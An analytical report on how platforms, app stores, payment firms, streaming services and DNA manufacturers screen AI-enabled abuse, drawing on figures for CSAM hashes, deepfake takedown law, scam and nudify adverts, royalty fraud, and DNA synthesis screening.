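Services can share fingerprints of pictures, called hashes, without sharing the pictures themselves, so they can all block a picture once one organisation has identified it. In the United States, the main list of hashes belongs to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the clearinghouse where companies must report child sexual abuse material. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

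The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse images and gets them removed, keeps a similar list. It adds AI-made images that are realistic enough to pass for photographs, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. UK law treats such images like photographs, so a platform can block them without working out whether AI made them.

When NCMEC has to ask a company to remove a picture, the picture stays up for an average of 2.6 days. A match at upload avoids that delay.

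Much of the material in circulation is old. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos in 2025. Of these, 28% of the videos and fewer than half of the images were unique. One child's pictures have appeared more than 1.4 million times in 20 years of submissions. These figures probably overstate the share of all abuse material that is copies, because hash matching is one of the main ways companies find files to report. But they show that a screen limited to known files can still catch a lot of material.

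The system's main weakness is that companies can choose not to use it. US law requires a company to report abuse images it knows about but not to look for them, as Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to NCMEC, but just over 300 submitted reports in 2025. The 78 companies that use the hash list presumably include some of the largest, but a picture they all block can still spread on a service that doesn't check for it.

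### A picture nobody has found yet

A new image matches nothing on the hash list until someone finds it, an analyst confirms what it shows and the participating companies receive its hash. Before generative AI, making a new abuse image usually meant abusing a child or laboriously editing a photograph, but now someone can make one with a prompt.

Suppose an offender makes 100 pictures and posts each one on ten services that share a list of hashes. If the first service finds each picture before the others receive it, hash matching can block 900 of the 1,000 uploads. If the offender instead generates 1,000 different pictures and posts each one once, hash matching blocks none of them. Real cases fall between these two, because people also save and repost AI-made pictures.

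To catch new pictures, a platform needs a classifier that scores what they show. Companies publish very little about how often their CSAM classifiers are wrong, and outsiders can't easily check because testing requires images that are illegal to possess. The IWF has legal permission to hold such images and helps technology companies develop and train their tools, but most researchers lack that permission.

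New abuse images are a tiny share of uploads, so even a classifier with low error rates can flag mostly harmless pictures. Suppose a platform receives 10 million pictures, including 100 new abuse images, and its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag 90 of the abuse images and about 10,000 harmless pictures, so only about 0.9% of the flagged pictures would be abuse images. These error rates are illustrative, but a false positive rate ten times lower would still raise that share only to about 8%. A false accusation of this crime can also do far more damage than wrongly removing an advert, so the platform can't act on the classifier's score alone.

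AI-made abuse images may be easier for classifiers to detect in one respect, because they tend to depict younger children, who should be easier for software to distinguish from adults. The IWF found that they most often depict children aged 7 to 10, compared with 11 to 13 for other abuse images. But 64% of the AI-made images fell into the UK's least severe category, compared with 50% of the others. That category includes pictures of nude or partly nude children in sexual poses, which are probably harder to distinguish from lawful pictures than sexual acts are.

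### What the IWF's figures show

In 2025, the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse. Of these, 4,586 were images, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF acted on that year. The other 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) puts the rise at 26,385%.

That percentage is so large mainly because the starting number was so small. If analysts had found 30 AI videos in 2024 rather than 13, the number would have grown 115-fold instead of 265-fold. Still, AI-made abuse videos went from being rare to something analysts see every day, and more searching alone is unlikely to explain the 3,430 additional videos. The IWF also placed 65% of the AI videos in the UK's most serious category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

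The 1% figure is less reliable than it looks. IWF analysts can identify some AI images only because they know the victim and know that the scene never happened. If just 1% of the images they classed as photographs were AI-made, the true number of AI-made images would be about 9,000 rather than 4,586. On the other hand, a few people can raise the count a lot, because some creators generate large sets of images of the same child.

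The IWF also expects to miss much of the material, because people make it on their own computers and share it in closed groups or over encrypted connections. In December 2025, analysts looking at one dark web forum found 202 downloadable models for making abuse images, including some that reproduce the likeness of known victims. People usually use open-weight models for this purpose, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use cloud-based generators, for fear that the company could identify them.

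The IWF's figures can therefore show that AI-made abuse material is growing and becoming more realistic, but not how much of it exists. They also can't show how much of it screening stops, because the IWF may never learn of an image that a platform blocks at upload.

### 1.5 million reports, and what was in them

The American figures are much larger. NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. These reports are not a count of AI-made abuse images, so their more than twentyfold rise from 2024 to 2025 does not show that the problem grew by that much.

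Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how many people misread NCMEC's figures for the first half of 2025. NCMEC disclosed 485,000 AI-linked reports, including 380,000 from Amazon. *The New York Times* ran the story under a headline about AI-generated abuse images "flooding the internet", and the press release for a Senate bill cited the article. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that none of Amazon's reports involved AI-made material. Amazon had been scanning the data it used to train its AI models and had reported matches with known abuse images of real children.

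Many of those matches were probably also wrong. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold" and that this produced "a high percentage of false positives". Amazon's reports included neither the files nor their hashes, so NCMEC couldn't check the matches and the police had nothing to act on.

The confusion arose because the reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI". Companies tick it for an AI-made picture, but also for an old photograph in training data or a text prompt that a model refused. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* has since broken down the full-year total. The figures are rounded, so they don't add up to exactly 1.5 million.

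| What the 2025 reports described | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, with no text prompt included | 145,000 |
| A link to AI, with too little information to say what it was | 133,000 |
| Users who tried to generate abuse images by uploading a file with a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Abuse images that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
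| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse images | 7,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as exploiting a child through chat | 3,000 |

Only about 7,000 reports, or 0.5% of the total, clearly describe somebody generating or possessing AI-made abuse images. The true number is probably higher, since some of the 133,000 unclear reports may also describe this. Without Amazon's reports, the total still rose five- or sixfold from 2024, but some of that increase may have come from more companies checking what users do with their AI tools.

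Most of the remaining reports also provide little evidence about screening at the point of distribution. When a user uploads a file to an image generator and types a prompt, the company that runs the generator sees both. A report of this kind comes from a model-level safeguard, and the requested picture may never have been generated, let alone reached a social network.

Future totals may be just as hard to interpret. NCMEC notes that Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026. If Amazon now sends fewer false matches, the total for 2026 could fall even if offenders make more abuse images.

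The same data contain a better measure of how well companies recognise AI-made material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff categorised more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received as AI-made, while companies had marked only about 11,000 that way. Nearly all reports come from companies, so they seem to have missed the AI origin of more than 90% of these files. They still found and reported the files, so this failure didn't leave the pictures online. It mainly affects the police, who need to know whether a picture shows a child currently at risk.

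### When the victim is an adult

A nude picture of a woman is usually lawful if she agreed to its publication, so the platform has to learn from her whether she did.

StopNCII.org is a free service that lets adults report an intimate picture of themselves to many platforms at once. Software on their phone or computer computes a hash of the picture, and only the hash leaves the device. StopNCII passes the hash to participating companies, which compare it with what people upload. NCMEC has a similar service for pictures of people under 18. In 2025, it received more than 130,000 requests covering over 273,000 images and videos.

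These services can work before a picture spreads, which helps when a woman's former partner threatens to post a photograph that she also has. They are less useful against deepfakes, because a victim can't hash a fake she has never seen, and by the time she finds one, other people have usually seen it too. If its maker generates 20 more, each of those needs its own hash. Because nobody at StopNCII sees the pictures, a platform may want to check a match before removing anything, in case someone has submitted the hash of a lawful picture to get it taken down.

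### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether real or AI-made "digital forgeries". It also gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing this requirement on 19 May 2026.

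The Act's platform duties apply to public websites and apps that mainly host users' content, and to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images, according to WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live*. Email providers are exempt. Pictures of people in bikinis or underwear generally fall outside the Act's definition of an intimate image, so the Act doesn't cover many of the pictures Grok generated.

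A valid request must include the signature of the person in the picture or of someone authorised to act for her, enough information to find the picture, a short statement that she believes in good faith that it was published without her consent, and a way to contact her. The FTC says she doesn't need an account on the platform.

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to remove any "known identical copies". Each violation can cost it $53,088. Hash matching is the obvious way to find the copies, but it is unclear whether a cropped or recoloured version counts as "identical". The FTC suggests that platforms use hashes to keep the picture from coming back and share those hashes with StopNCII or NCMEC. Platforms don't have to do this, so a victim may have to make the same request on every site where the picture appears.

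How much exposure the 48-hour limit prevents depends on where the picture is posted. Suppose the woman in a deepfake finds it after a day and the platform takes two more days to remove it. In a social feed where the picture would get 950 of its 1,000 views in those three days, removal prevents 5% of them. On a pornography site where it would have received ten views a day for three years, removal prevents more than 99%. The law can therefore do a great deal for a woman who fears that an employer will find the picture by searching for her name, but much less for a girl whose classmates have all seen it before it is removed.

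### Whether platforms comply

The best evidence that legal pressure makes a difference comes from an experiment run on X before the platform duties applied. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes how Qiwei Li and colleagues at the University of Michigan uploaded 50 AI-generated nudes of people who don't exist, then reported them while posing as the people pictured. They reported 25 as copyright violations, and X removed all of them within 25 hours. The other 25, which they reported under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity, were all still online three weeks later.

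With a sample of 25, X's true removal rate under its own rule could have been as high as 11%, but that is still far below the rate for copyright notices. Li concludes that platforms respond to the law rather than to their own policies. That is encouraging for the Take It Down Act, though copyright law puts a different kind of pressure on platforms. A copyright owner can sue a platform that ignores a valid notice, and the damages can be ruinous, while a victim who gets no response under the Take It Down Act can only complain to the FTC and hope that it acts.

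Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* found that, in the week before the deadline, all but one of the 16 apps and platforms it checked had some way to report a deepfake nude. The exception was Apple. Several forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's appeared to require an account. Indicator didn't test whether the platforms remove what people report.

WilmerHale notes that the Department of Justice has won its first conviction under the Act's criminal provisions and obtained a warrant to seize two domains that published deepfakes. Before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. The day after the deadline, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools and appeared to have no removal process (FTC, 2026).

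The FTC does not appear to have announced any lawsuit or fine against a platform under the Act by early December 2026. In September, it was still asking victims to submit complaints (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). Investigations take time, so six months without a public case doesn't mean the agency has found nothing. Experts who spoke to CyberScoop before the deadline questioned whether the agency had the resources to enforce the law.

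Platforms could answer part of the question by publishing how many requests they receive and how quickly they respond, but the Act doesn't require it. Those that do publish will probably be slow. Snap's *Transparency Report* for July to December 2025 came out on 30 June 2026. On that schedule, figures for the first full half-year under the Act would arrive in mid-2027.

### Fast removal and lawful pictures

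Critics of the Act argue that it gives platforms a reason to remove whatever anyone reports. Platforms risk a fine if they leave up an illegal picture, but they aren't liable for removing a lawful one in good faith. The Act gives the person who posted the picture no right to appeal, and it has no penalty for false requests. Pfefferkorn, who studies online abuse at Stanford, told Indicator that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She is particularly worried about trans people, political speech and sex workers who publish their own pictures. Trump told Congress in 2025 that he planned to use the law himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online".

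The critics are right that the immunity gives platforms an incentive to remove lawful pictures when in doubt. The law firm WilmerHale tells its clients that the immunity "supports prompt action in close cases". But no one has published a count of the lawful pictures that platforms have removed under the Act, so nobody yet knows how often this happens.

Supporters of screening can reply that missing a deepfake does more damage than wrongly removing a lawful picture, because a platform can restore the picture a week later but can't make people forget the deepfake. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which the IWF cites, nearly 70% of people whose childhood abuse had been photographed or filmed said they constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% had already been recognised. The survey covered real abuse rather than deepfakes, but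 a woman whose colleagues may have seen a convincing fake has reason for a similar fear. Every extra hour the fake stays online gives more people a chance to see it and save a copy.

Much of this disagreement depends on how many removal requests are false. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 requests and can either grant them all or check each one. Suppose also that checking would stop 80% of the false requests but wrongly reject 5% of the genuine ones, for example because a victim can't prove that she is the person in the picture. If 100 requests are false, checking keeps 80 lawful pictures online but rejects 45 victims' requests. If only 10 are false, it keeps 8 lawful pictures online but rejects about 50 victims' requests. Most people would probably want the platform to grant every request if only 10 were false, but many would hesitate if 100 were.

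A platform can partly avoid this choice by hiding a reported picture immediately, telling the person who posted it, and restoring it if that person shows it is lawful. The victim gets protection within hours, and a sex worker whose rival reported her pictures can get them back. Nothing in the Act prevents this. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US law* urges companies to use their complaint data to make their decisions more accurate. An appeals process would help, because a platform can't tell which requests were false if it never hears from the people whose pictures it removes.

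## What happens where gatekeepers handle money, as with ads, app stores and royalties?

People who run fraudulent adverts, sell "nudify" apps or upload songs for bots to play expect to earn money from it, unlike someone who posts an intimate deepfake out of spite. That money usually passes through a gatekeeper, which can therefore make the misuse unprofitable as well as block it. Whether it does so depends heavily on who profits. The music service Deezer refuses to pay for plays it judges fraudulent, while Meta estimated internally that a tenth of its 2024 revenue would come from adverts for scams and banned goods.

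### Taking the profit out

A company that charges or pays people can demand proof of identity first, which makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a new name. It can hold back a payment while it checks for fraud. It can also leave an item online but pay nothing for it (demonetisation), or refuse to do business with the customer at all.

These tools can stop misuse without catching every item. Suppose a fraudster spends $1,000 on fake accounts that play AI-made songs, and expects $3,000 in royalties. If the music service spots 70% of the fake plays before it pays, the fraudster receives $900 and loses $100. Anyone who foresees this loss won't bother, so catching 70% of the fake plays could prevent all of the fraud. The fraud becomes unprofitable once the share caught exceeds 1 − (cost ÷ expected income), which is two-thirds here.

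The method fails when fraud costs very little compared with what it can earn. By the same formula, if the fraudster could earn $3,000 by spending only $30, the service would have to catch 99% of the fake plays to remove the profit.

### Deepfake adverts and the 95% rule

A typical deepfake scam advert shows a famous person recommending an investment and links to a page that collects payment details. Which?'s *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads* cites a campaign that used deepfakes of the British politician Keir Starmer. The fraudsters spent more than £21,000 on over 250 adverts in one month, which they could recover by defrauding a single victim of the same amount.

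Most of what outsiders know about how Meta handles such adverts comes from internal documents that Reuters obtained. The Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the agency's articles from November and December 2025. To buy an advert on Facebook or Instagram, a customer needs little more than an account with a name and a birth date. Meta's systems review the advert, which then competes in an auction for space in people's feeds.

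Horwitz tested Meta's review by buying adverts that promised a return of 10% a week, or more than 14,000% a year. They began running within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 people. Horwitz had bought them through agencies that rent out specially protected accounts. If software flags an advert from such an account, the advert keeps running until a person checks it, which can take days. Meta's AI tool also offered Horwitz ten new versions of the advert, one of which included the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

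The table sets the main findings from the documents beside the replies of Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone.

| What Reuters found in the documents | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Meta projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate adverts; Stone gave no new figure |
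| Meta bans an advertiser only if its software is at least 95% certain of fraud, and charges less certain cases higher prices | The higher prices make suspicious advertisers less competitive; in tests, scam reports fell and ad revenue fell slightly |
| In the first half of 2025, the team vetting advertisers could not take actions that cost more than 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |

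The 95% rule protects fraudsters as well as honest advertisers. If Meta's scores are accurate, 900 out of 1,000 advertisers scoring 90% are fraudsters, and all 1,000 can keep buying adverts. A high threshold would make sense if a ban were final, but an honest advertiser can usually prove its identity, so Meta could suspend all 1,000 and let the 100 honest ones return once they had shown their documents.

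Charging suspected scammers more for adverts probably works better against some frauds than others. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion high-risk scam adverts a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them, or roughly $1.30 per thousand views. A 50% surcharge might ruin someone who sells shoddy $20 gadgets on thin margins. It would make little difference to an investment fraudster, who would pay about $2,000 instead of $1,300 for a million views and needs only one victim with savings to cover it.

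Meta's rules also have gaps, which better software would not fix. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's policies. The rest included adverts for fake concert tickets and fake jobs at well-known companies.

These figures cover all scam adverts, and nobody knows what share of them fraudsters made with AI, but AI is certainly part of the problem. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Grandma got her gun* (2026) describes scam adverts for fake gun permits that reached millions of people on Meta's platforms and often used AI-generated material to deceive older people.

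### What stricter checks changed

The most convincing evidence that enforcement works comes from Meta's ad business in China, where the government blocks Facebook but lets businesses advertise to foreigners. Meta calculated that 19% of its Chinese revenue came from scams and other banned ads. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

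A fall and a rise that each follow a change in enforcement are harder to attribute to other causes than a single fall would be. Meta had also let new Chinese agencies in for a time, so the team's absence may not explain the whole rebound. Stone told Reuters that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not order its disbanding.

The evidence on identity checks is more mixed. Taiwan and Singapore require platforms to verify advertisers, and in Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam adverts in such places by up to 29%. But Meta's system then showed the blocked adverts more often in other countries. According to one internal document, the harm would move along with the revenue. If three-quarters of the blocked views moved abroad, a 29% cut in Taiwan would be equivalent to a net cut of only about 7%. Verifying advertisers in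 every country would prevent this shift.

Taiwan's digital ministry reports much larger effects. It told Reuters that stricter rules had cut investment scam adverts by 96% and adverts impersonating people by 94% over the past year. However, Taiwan also built an AI system to scan Meta's adverts, opened a website where citizens can report them, and set up partnerships to detect scams. The ministry's figures cover the effect of all these measures together on two kinds of scam, while Meta's 29% covers only the immediate effect of verification, so both can be right.

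Fraudsters can also get around identity checks. Consultants hired by Meta found that Chinese fraudsters used AI to generate fake documents, and that buying access to someone else's account was "trivially easy". Checking the agency that owns an account does little if the agency rents the account to strangers.

Face matching targets impersonation more directly. Software compares the face in a suspicious advert with pictures of public figures whom fraudsters often imitate. It doesn't have to work out whether AI made the video, which detectors often get wrong. If the advert comes from an unknown buyer, a match is a good reason to stop it and ask the celebrity, but it doesn't prove fraud, because celebrities do endorse products. Singapore's authorities told Reuters that they would widen their rules on verification, some of which make face recognition compulsory. Taiwan's 94% doesn't show how well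 face matching works, because many other measures contributed to it.

Meta's public evidence of progress is mainly its own counts. Stone said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. Reports can fall because there are fewer scams, but also because people stop reporting when nothing happens. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters' messages.

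Meta has also influenced what outsiders can measure. In Japan, its staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people searched for in its public Ad Library, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent adverts they found. Soon they found none. The deletions removed real scams, as Stone pointed out, but they made those searches a poor guide to adverts that used other words.

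In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission concluded that millions of scam adverts had produced billions of views in the EU. It singled out AI-made impersonations of public figures as a risk Meta had not properly assessed, and suggested advertiser verification as a remedy. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can still contest them before any final decision.

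### Nudify apps in the stores

Nudify apps sell the means to make intimate deepfakes, so a store that refuses one can prevent pictures that wouldn't match any list of hashes. Apple and Google both ban such apps. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, tested dozens of apps on AI-made pictures of women who don't exist for its report *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*. It found 64 apps that could undress a woman or put her in a bikini or similar clothing. Google's store had 55 of them and Apple's had 47, with 38 in both.

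People had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times, but many of the apps are general picture or video editors, so the figure doesn't measure how many people made fake nudes. Their range of uses also explains how they passed review. A reviewer reading the description would see a tool for making funny videos, and would discover the problem only by asking the app to undress somebody.

A more systematic audit suggests that the stores seldom insist on safeguards against this. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026), a study from Cornell and Georgetown, examined apps that put one person's face on another's body. Of the 155 apps tested by hand, 109 could make a deepfake nude, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. Another 16 refused some attempts, which leaves 30 that refused them all, so a face-swapping app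 can have working safeguards.

Both stores acted after journalists contacted them. Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps from the January audit, and Google removed 31. Bonifield (2026) reported that Apple later restored two. Some developers also fixed their apps. The Polish company behind a dress-up app released a stricter Android version within days of the test. A store can therefore get a developer to add a safeguard by threatening to remove the app, which keeps the app available for harmless uses.

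But the stores did not keep looking for such apps. When the Tech Transparency Project searched both stores again in April for terms such as "nudify" and "face swap", about 40% of the apps that came up could undress women. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

It is unclear how many of the removed apps have come back. Apart from Apple's two, at least one app, Sintry, disappeared from Google's store and returned with a "mature" rating. Counting returns would be a poor way to judge whether the removals worked unless somebody retested each app, because some may have been fixed and others only renamed.

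### Nudify adverts that keep coming back

The same tools also advertise on social media. In June 2025, Meta announced new technology to detect nudify adverts. It also sued a company that had kept placing them after repeated removals. Even so, Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted more than 25,000 such adverts on Meta's platforms in 2025.

*Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports at least 11,336 of these ads between February and early September 2026. That is about 1,600 a month, compared with 2,100 a month in 2025. Both figures are minimums that depend on how hard Indicator searched, so the difference may not reflect a real decline.

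Meta eventually removed 85.7% of the adverts in the 2026 audit, but the adverts still reached millions of users. Removing that share before anyone saw them would have been a respectable result. Meta sells views, so an advert it removes after a week may already have delivered everything the advertiser paid for.

At least 5,909 of the adverts, or 52%, promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Meta could have stopped these without an AI detector, by checking each new advert against a list of those websites and publishers. Meta told Indicator that criminals keep changing their tactics to get past moderation, which may explain why it missed the other 48%, but not why it missed adverts from publishers or for websites it already knew about.

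The agencies that sell Meta's adverts make repeat offending easier. In *Meta's Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads*, the Tech Transparency Project traced 210 Facebook pages to GatherOne, one of Meta's authorised agencies in China. Forty-three of the pages had run more than 7,600 adverts for apps that the researchers confirmed could nudify women. Meta had removed adverts from 179 of the pages, but at least two dozen kept advertising. One page ran another 340 adverts after Meta removed one under its policy on child sexual exploitation.

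GatherOne told the researchers that it had stopped accepting new accounts for nudify and face-swapping services. Meta told Bloomberg that it takes "aggressive steps" against nudify apps and that advertisers who break its rules risk financial penalties and losing their accounts. However, Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) reported in September that Meta had failed to detect 332 adverts containing CSAM that year, many of them for nudify apps.

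### When payment companies refuse

Many nudify tools are websites, so they don't need an app store, but they still have to collect money, usually by credit card or in cryptocurrency. A payment company can hurt such a site by refusing to serve it, without looking at any images. The site can switch to cryptocurrency, but a curious teenager is less likely to have any.

In May 2025, the model-hosting site Civitai lost its card processor because it allowed explicit AI content. It also banned models that depict real people, citing payment companies' demands and new laws. Civitai had been the main source of such models. Its own rules had not kept sexual images of real people off the site, and pressure from payment companies helped bring about the broader ban.

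404 Media reported in July 2025 that users had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, another hosting site. That would be about a seventh of the almost 35,000 models of particular people that *Deepfakes on Demand* had counted. The rest may be harder to find, or may be on sites where nobody has counted them. No before-and-after measurement shows whether people made fewer intimate deepfakes.

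Mr. Deepfakes, then the best-known website for deepfake pornography, closed in May 2025. A notice on the site gave the loss of a "critical service provider" as the reason but didn't name the company. The closure is evidence that such sites depend on suppliers, but it doesn't show that a payment company shut this one down.

Payment companies also cause a lot of over-removal. Civitai's ban covers a harmless caricature of a president and a model that an actress makes of her own face. A July 2025 case at the games marketplace Itch.io was similar, though it was not about AI. After campaigners complained to payment companies about a game featuring sexual violence, Itch.io hid all its adult games, including many that had nothing to do with violence, from search while it reviewed them. It later restored the free ones.

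Pressure from payment companies predictably leads sites to remove lawful material. A social network can remove one post, but a card processor's main threat is to cut off the whole site. A site that could lose all its income over a few items has good reason to remove thousands of lawful ones that look similar. The people who made them have no contract with the processor and nowhere to appeal.

### Songs that only bots play

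Most music streaming services put a share of their revenue into a pool and divide it according to what people play. A fraudster uploads songs, has bots play them and takes money that would otherwise go to other musicians. AI makes this easier because the fraudster can generate thousands of songs and spread the plays over them, so that no single song attracts attention.

Deezer, a French service, has published the most about the problem. The figures in Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, are the company's own:

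| Measure | Deezer's figure |
|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated songs uploaded per day | nearly 90,000, more than half of all uploads on peak days |
| Share of all plays that go to these songs | 1–3% |
| Share of those plays that were fraudulent in 2025 | up to 85% |
| AI songs excluded from recommendations, January 2025 to August 2026 | over 42 million |

If AI songs received 2% of plays and 85% of those were fraudulent, fraudulent plays of AI songs would make up 1.7% of all plays. With a royalty pool of €100 million, Deezer would save other musicians €1.7 million by catching them all. AI songs' share of uploads is far larger than the share of royalties that fraudsters would take, because almost nobody listens to most of the songs.

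Deezer labels every song that its detector identifies as fully AI-generated and leaves it out of automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. But it withholds royalties only for plays that it judges fraudulent, whether a person or an AI made the song, so AI music with a genuine audience still earns royalties.

In July 2026, Deezer also began deleting AI songs that fraudsters had used or that nobody had played for six months, as PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reports. Deleting the unplayed songs can't prevent much harm, since they had no listeners and earned nothing.

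The 85% figure is a maximum, and it depends on Deezer's own judgement of which plays are fake. Deezer's policy of not recommending AI songs also raises the figure, because real people then play them less and bots account for a larger share of the remaining plays. The share of plays doesn't prove Deezer's conclusion that people upload AI songs mainly for fraud, because a few fraudsters could produce most of the plays while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that nobody hears.

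Real listeners play some AI music, often without knowing it. Deezer reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined from other services in October already had at least one fully AI-generated song in their playlists. In a related survey of streaming users, 74% thought they had none. People who switch to Deezer may differ from other listeners, and one song in a playlist of hundreds accounts for few plays, but the 57% figure suggests that AI songs circulate widely on services that do less to limit them.

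A detector's mistakes matter more when being flagged has more serious consequences. If Deezer receives 90,000 human-made songs a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it excludes 90 songs a day from recommendations, and the musicians would notice only that they weren't getting listeners.

Deezer's figures don't show that its policy has reduced fraud. Uploads of AI songs have risen steadily since it introduced its detector in early 2025, and the company has published no comparison of fraudulent plays before and after. The rise doesn't prove that the policy has failed either, because music distributors send the same song to many services at once, and a fraudster loses little if one of them doesn't pay. In the earlier example, if Deezer supplied 5% of the expected $3,000 and withheld all of it, the fraudster would still make a profit of $1,850. To make the fraud unprofitable, most of the large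 services would have to withhold payment too, which may be one reason Deezer licenses its detector to others. Those licenses also give Deezer a commercial interest in promoting detection.

### Who gains when the gatekeeper looks away

The companies in these cases face very different consequences for letting misuse through, and their mistakes mostly favor their own interests.

| Gatekeeper | What it gains by letting misuse through | What it risks | Its typical mistake |
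|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, selling adverts | About $7 billion a year from high-risk scam adverts alone | Fines, users' trust | Acts late or not at all |
| Apple and Google, selling apps | Up to 30% of what the apps earn | Bad publicity | Acts when journalists call |
| Deezer, paying royalties | Almost nothing | Complaints from musicians and record companies | May limit honest AI music |
| Payment companies | A small fee on each sale | Scandal and legal trouble | Forces out lawful material |

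According to Meta's documents, staff estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion at 2024 levels. Meta expected fines of no more than $1 billion. On those numbers, verification would lose the company money however many users it protected. But Google chose to verify its advertisers and reported in 2025 that it had done so for more than 90% of them, so a company that depends on advertising can accept the cost.

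Greed explains the app stores' poor screening less well than it explains Meta's. The apps in the January audit had earned $117 million in total, so Apple and Google together took at most $35 million over the apps' lifetimes, a trivial sum for either company. Both companies did profit, as the Tech Transparency Project says, but they probably failed to screen the apps because testing thousands of them is tedious and nobody required it. If so, modest legal pressure might change the stores' behaviour more easily than Meta's.

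Changing Meta's behaviour takes greater pressure, and Taiwan applied enough by threatening a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta hurried to verify advertisers before the deadline. In 2025 it paid only about $590,000, for four violations.

The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, that would be about $9.9 billion based on its 2024 revenue, more than it earned in a year from high-risk scam adverts worldwide. Europe could change Meta's calculation as Taiwan did, but only if the Commission confirms its findings and Meta expects a fine close to the maximum.

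## Does screening work better when an AI design must be manufactured?

Screening probably does work better when an AI design must be manufactured, because a DNA manufacturer knows who its customers are, can take days to review a suspicious order, and can refuse it before anything harmful is made. In tests published in October 2025, updated screening software caught an average of 97% of the AI-redesigned dangerous proteins that seemed most likely to work. But some suppliers don't screen, and neither US nor UK law requires all of them to. The EU has proposed screening rules but does not appear to have adopted them.

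### From a design to a molecule

Proteins carry out most functions in living cells, and a few, such as the poison ricin, can kill. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Their order largely determines how the chain folds and what it does, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. AI tools can propose new strings, which helps researchers who want a better drug or enzyme.

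An AI protein design is a string of letters that can't poison anyone until someone makes the protein. Laboratories usually do this by putting DNA that encodes the protein into cells, which then produce it. Most users of AI design tools have to order that DNA from a manufacturer. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this step a key chokepoint because it is where digital designs become physical instructions.

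A company that screens an order does roughly the following:

1. Software compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
2. The company checks the customer. A survey by DSIT and RAND Europe, a British ministry and a research institute, defines this as verifying identity and legitimacy, including the customer's affiliation and purpose.
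3. If either check raises a concern, an employee looks at the order and can ask the customer to explain it.
4. The company ships the DNA, refuses the order or reports it to the authorities.

The two checks make up for each other's weaknesses. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, but the software can't detect that reason. An identity check alone would miss an alarming order from a customer with a respectable address.

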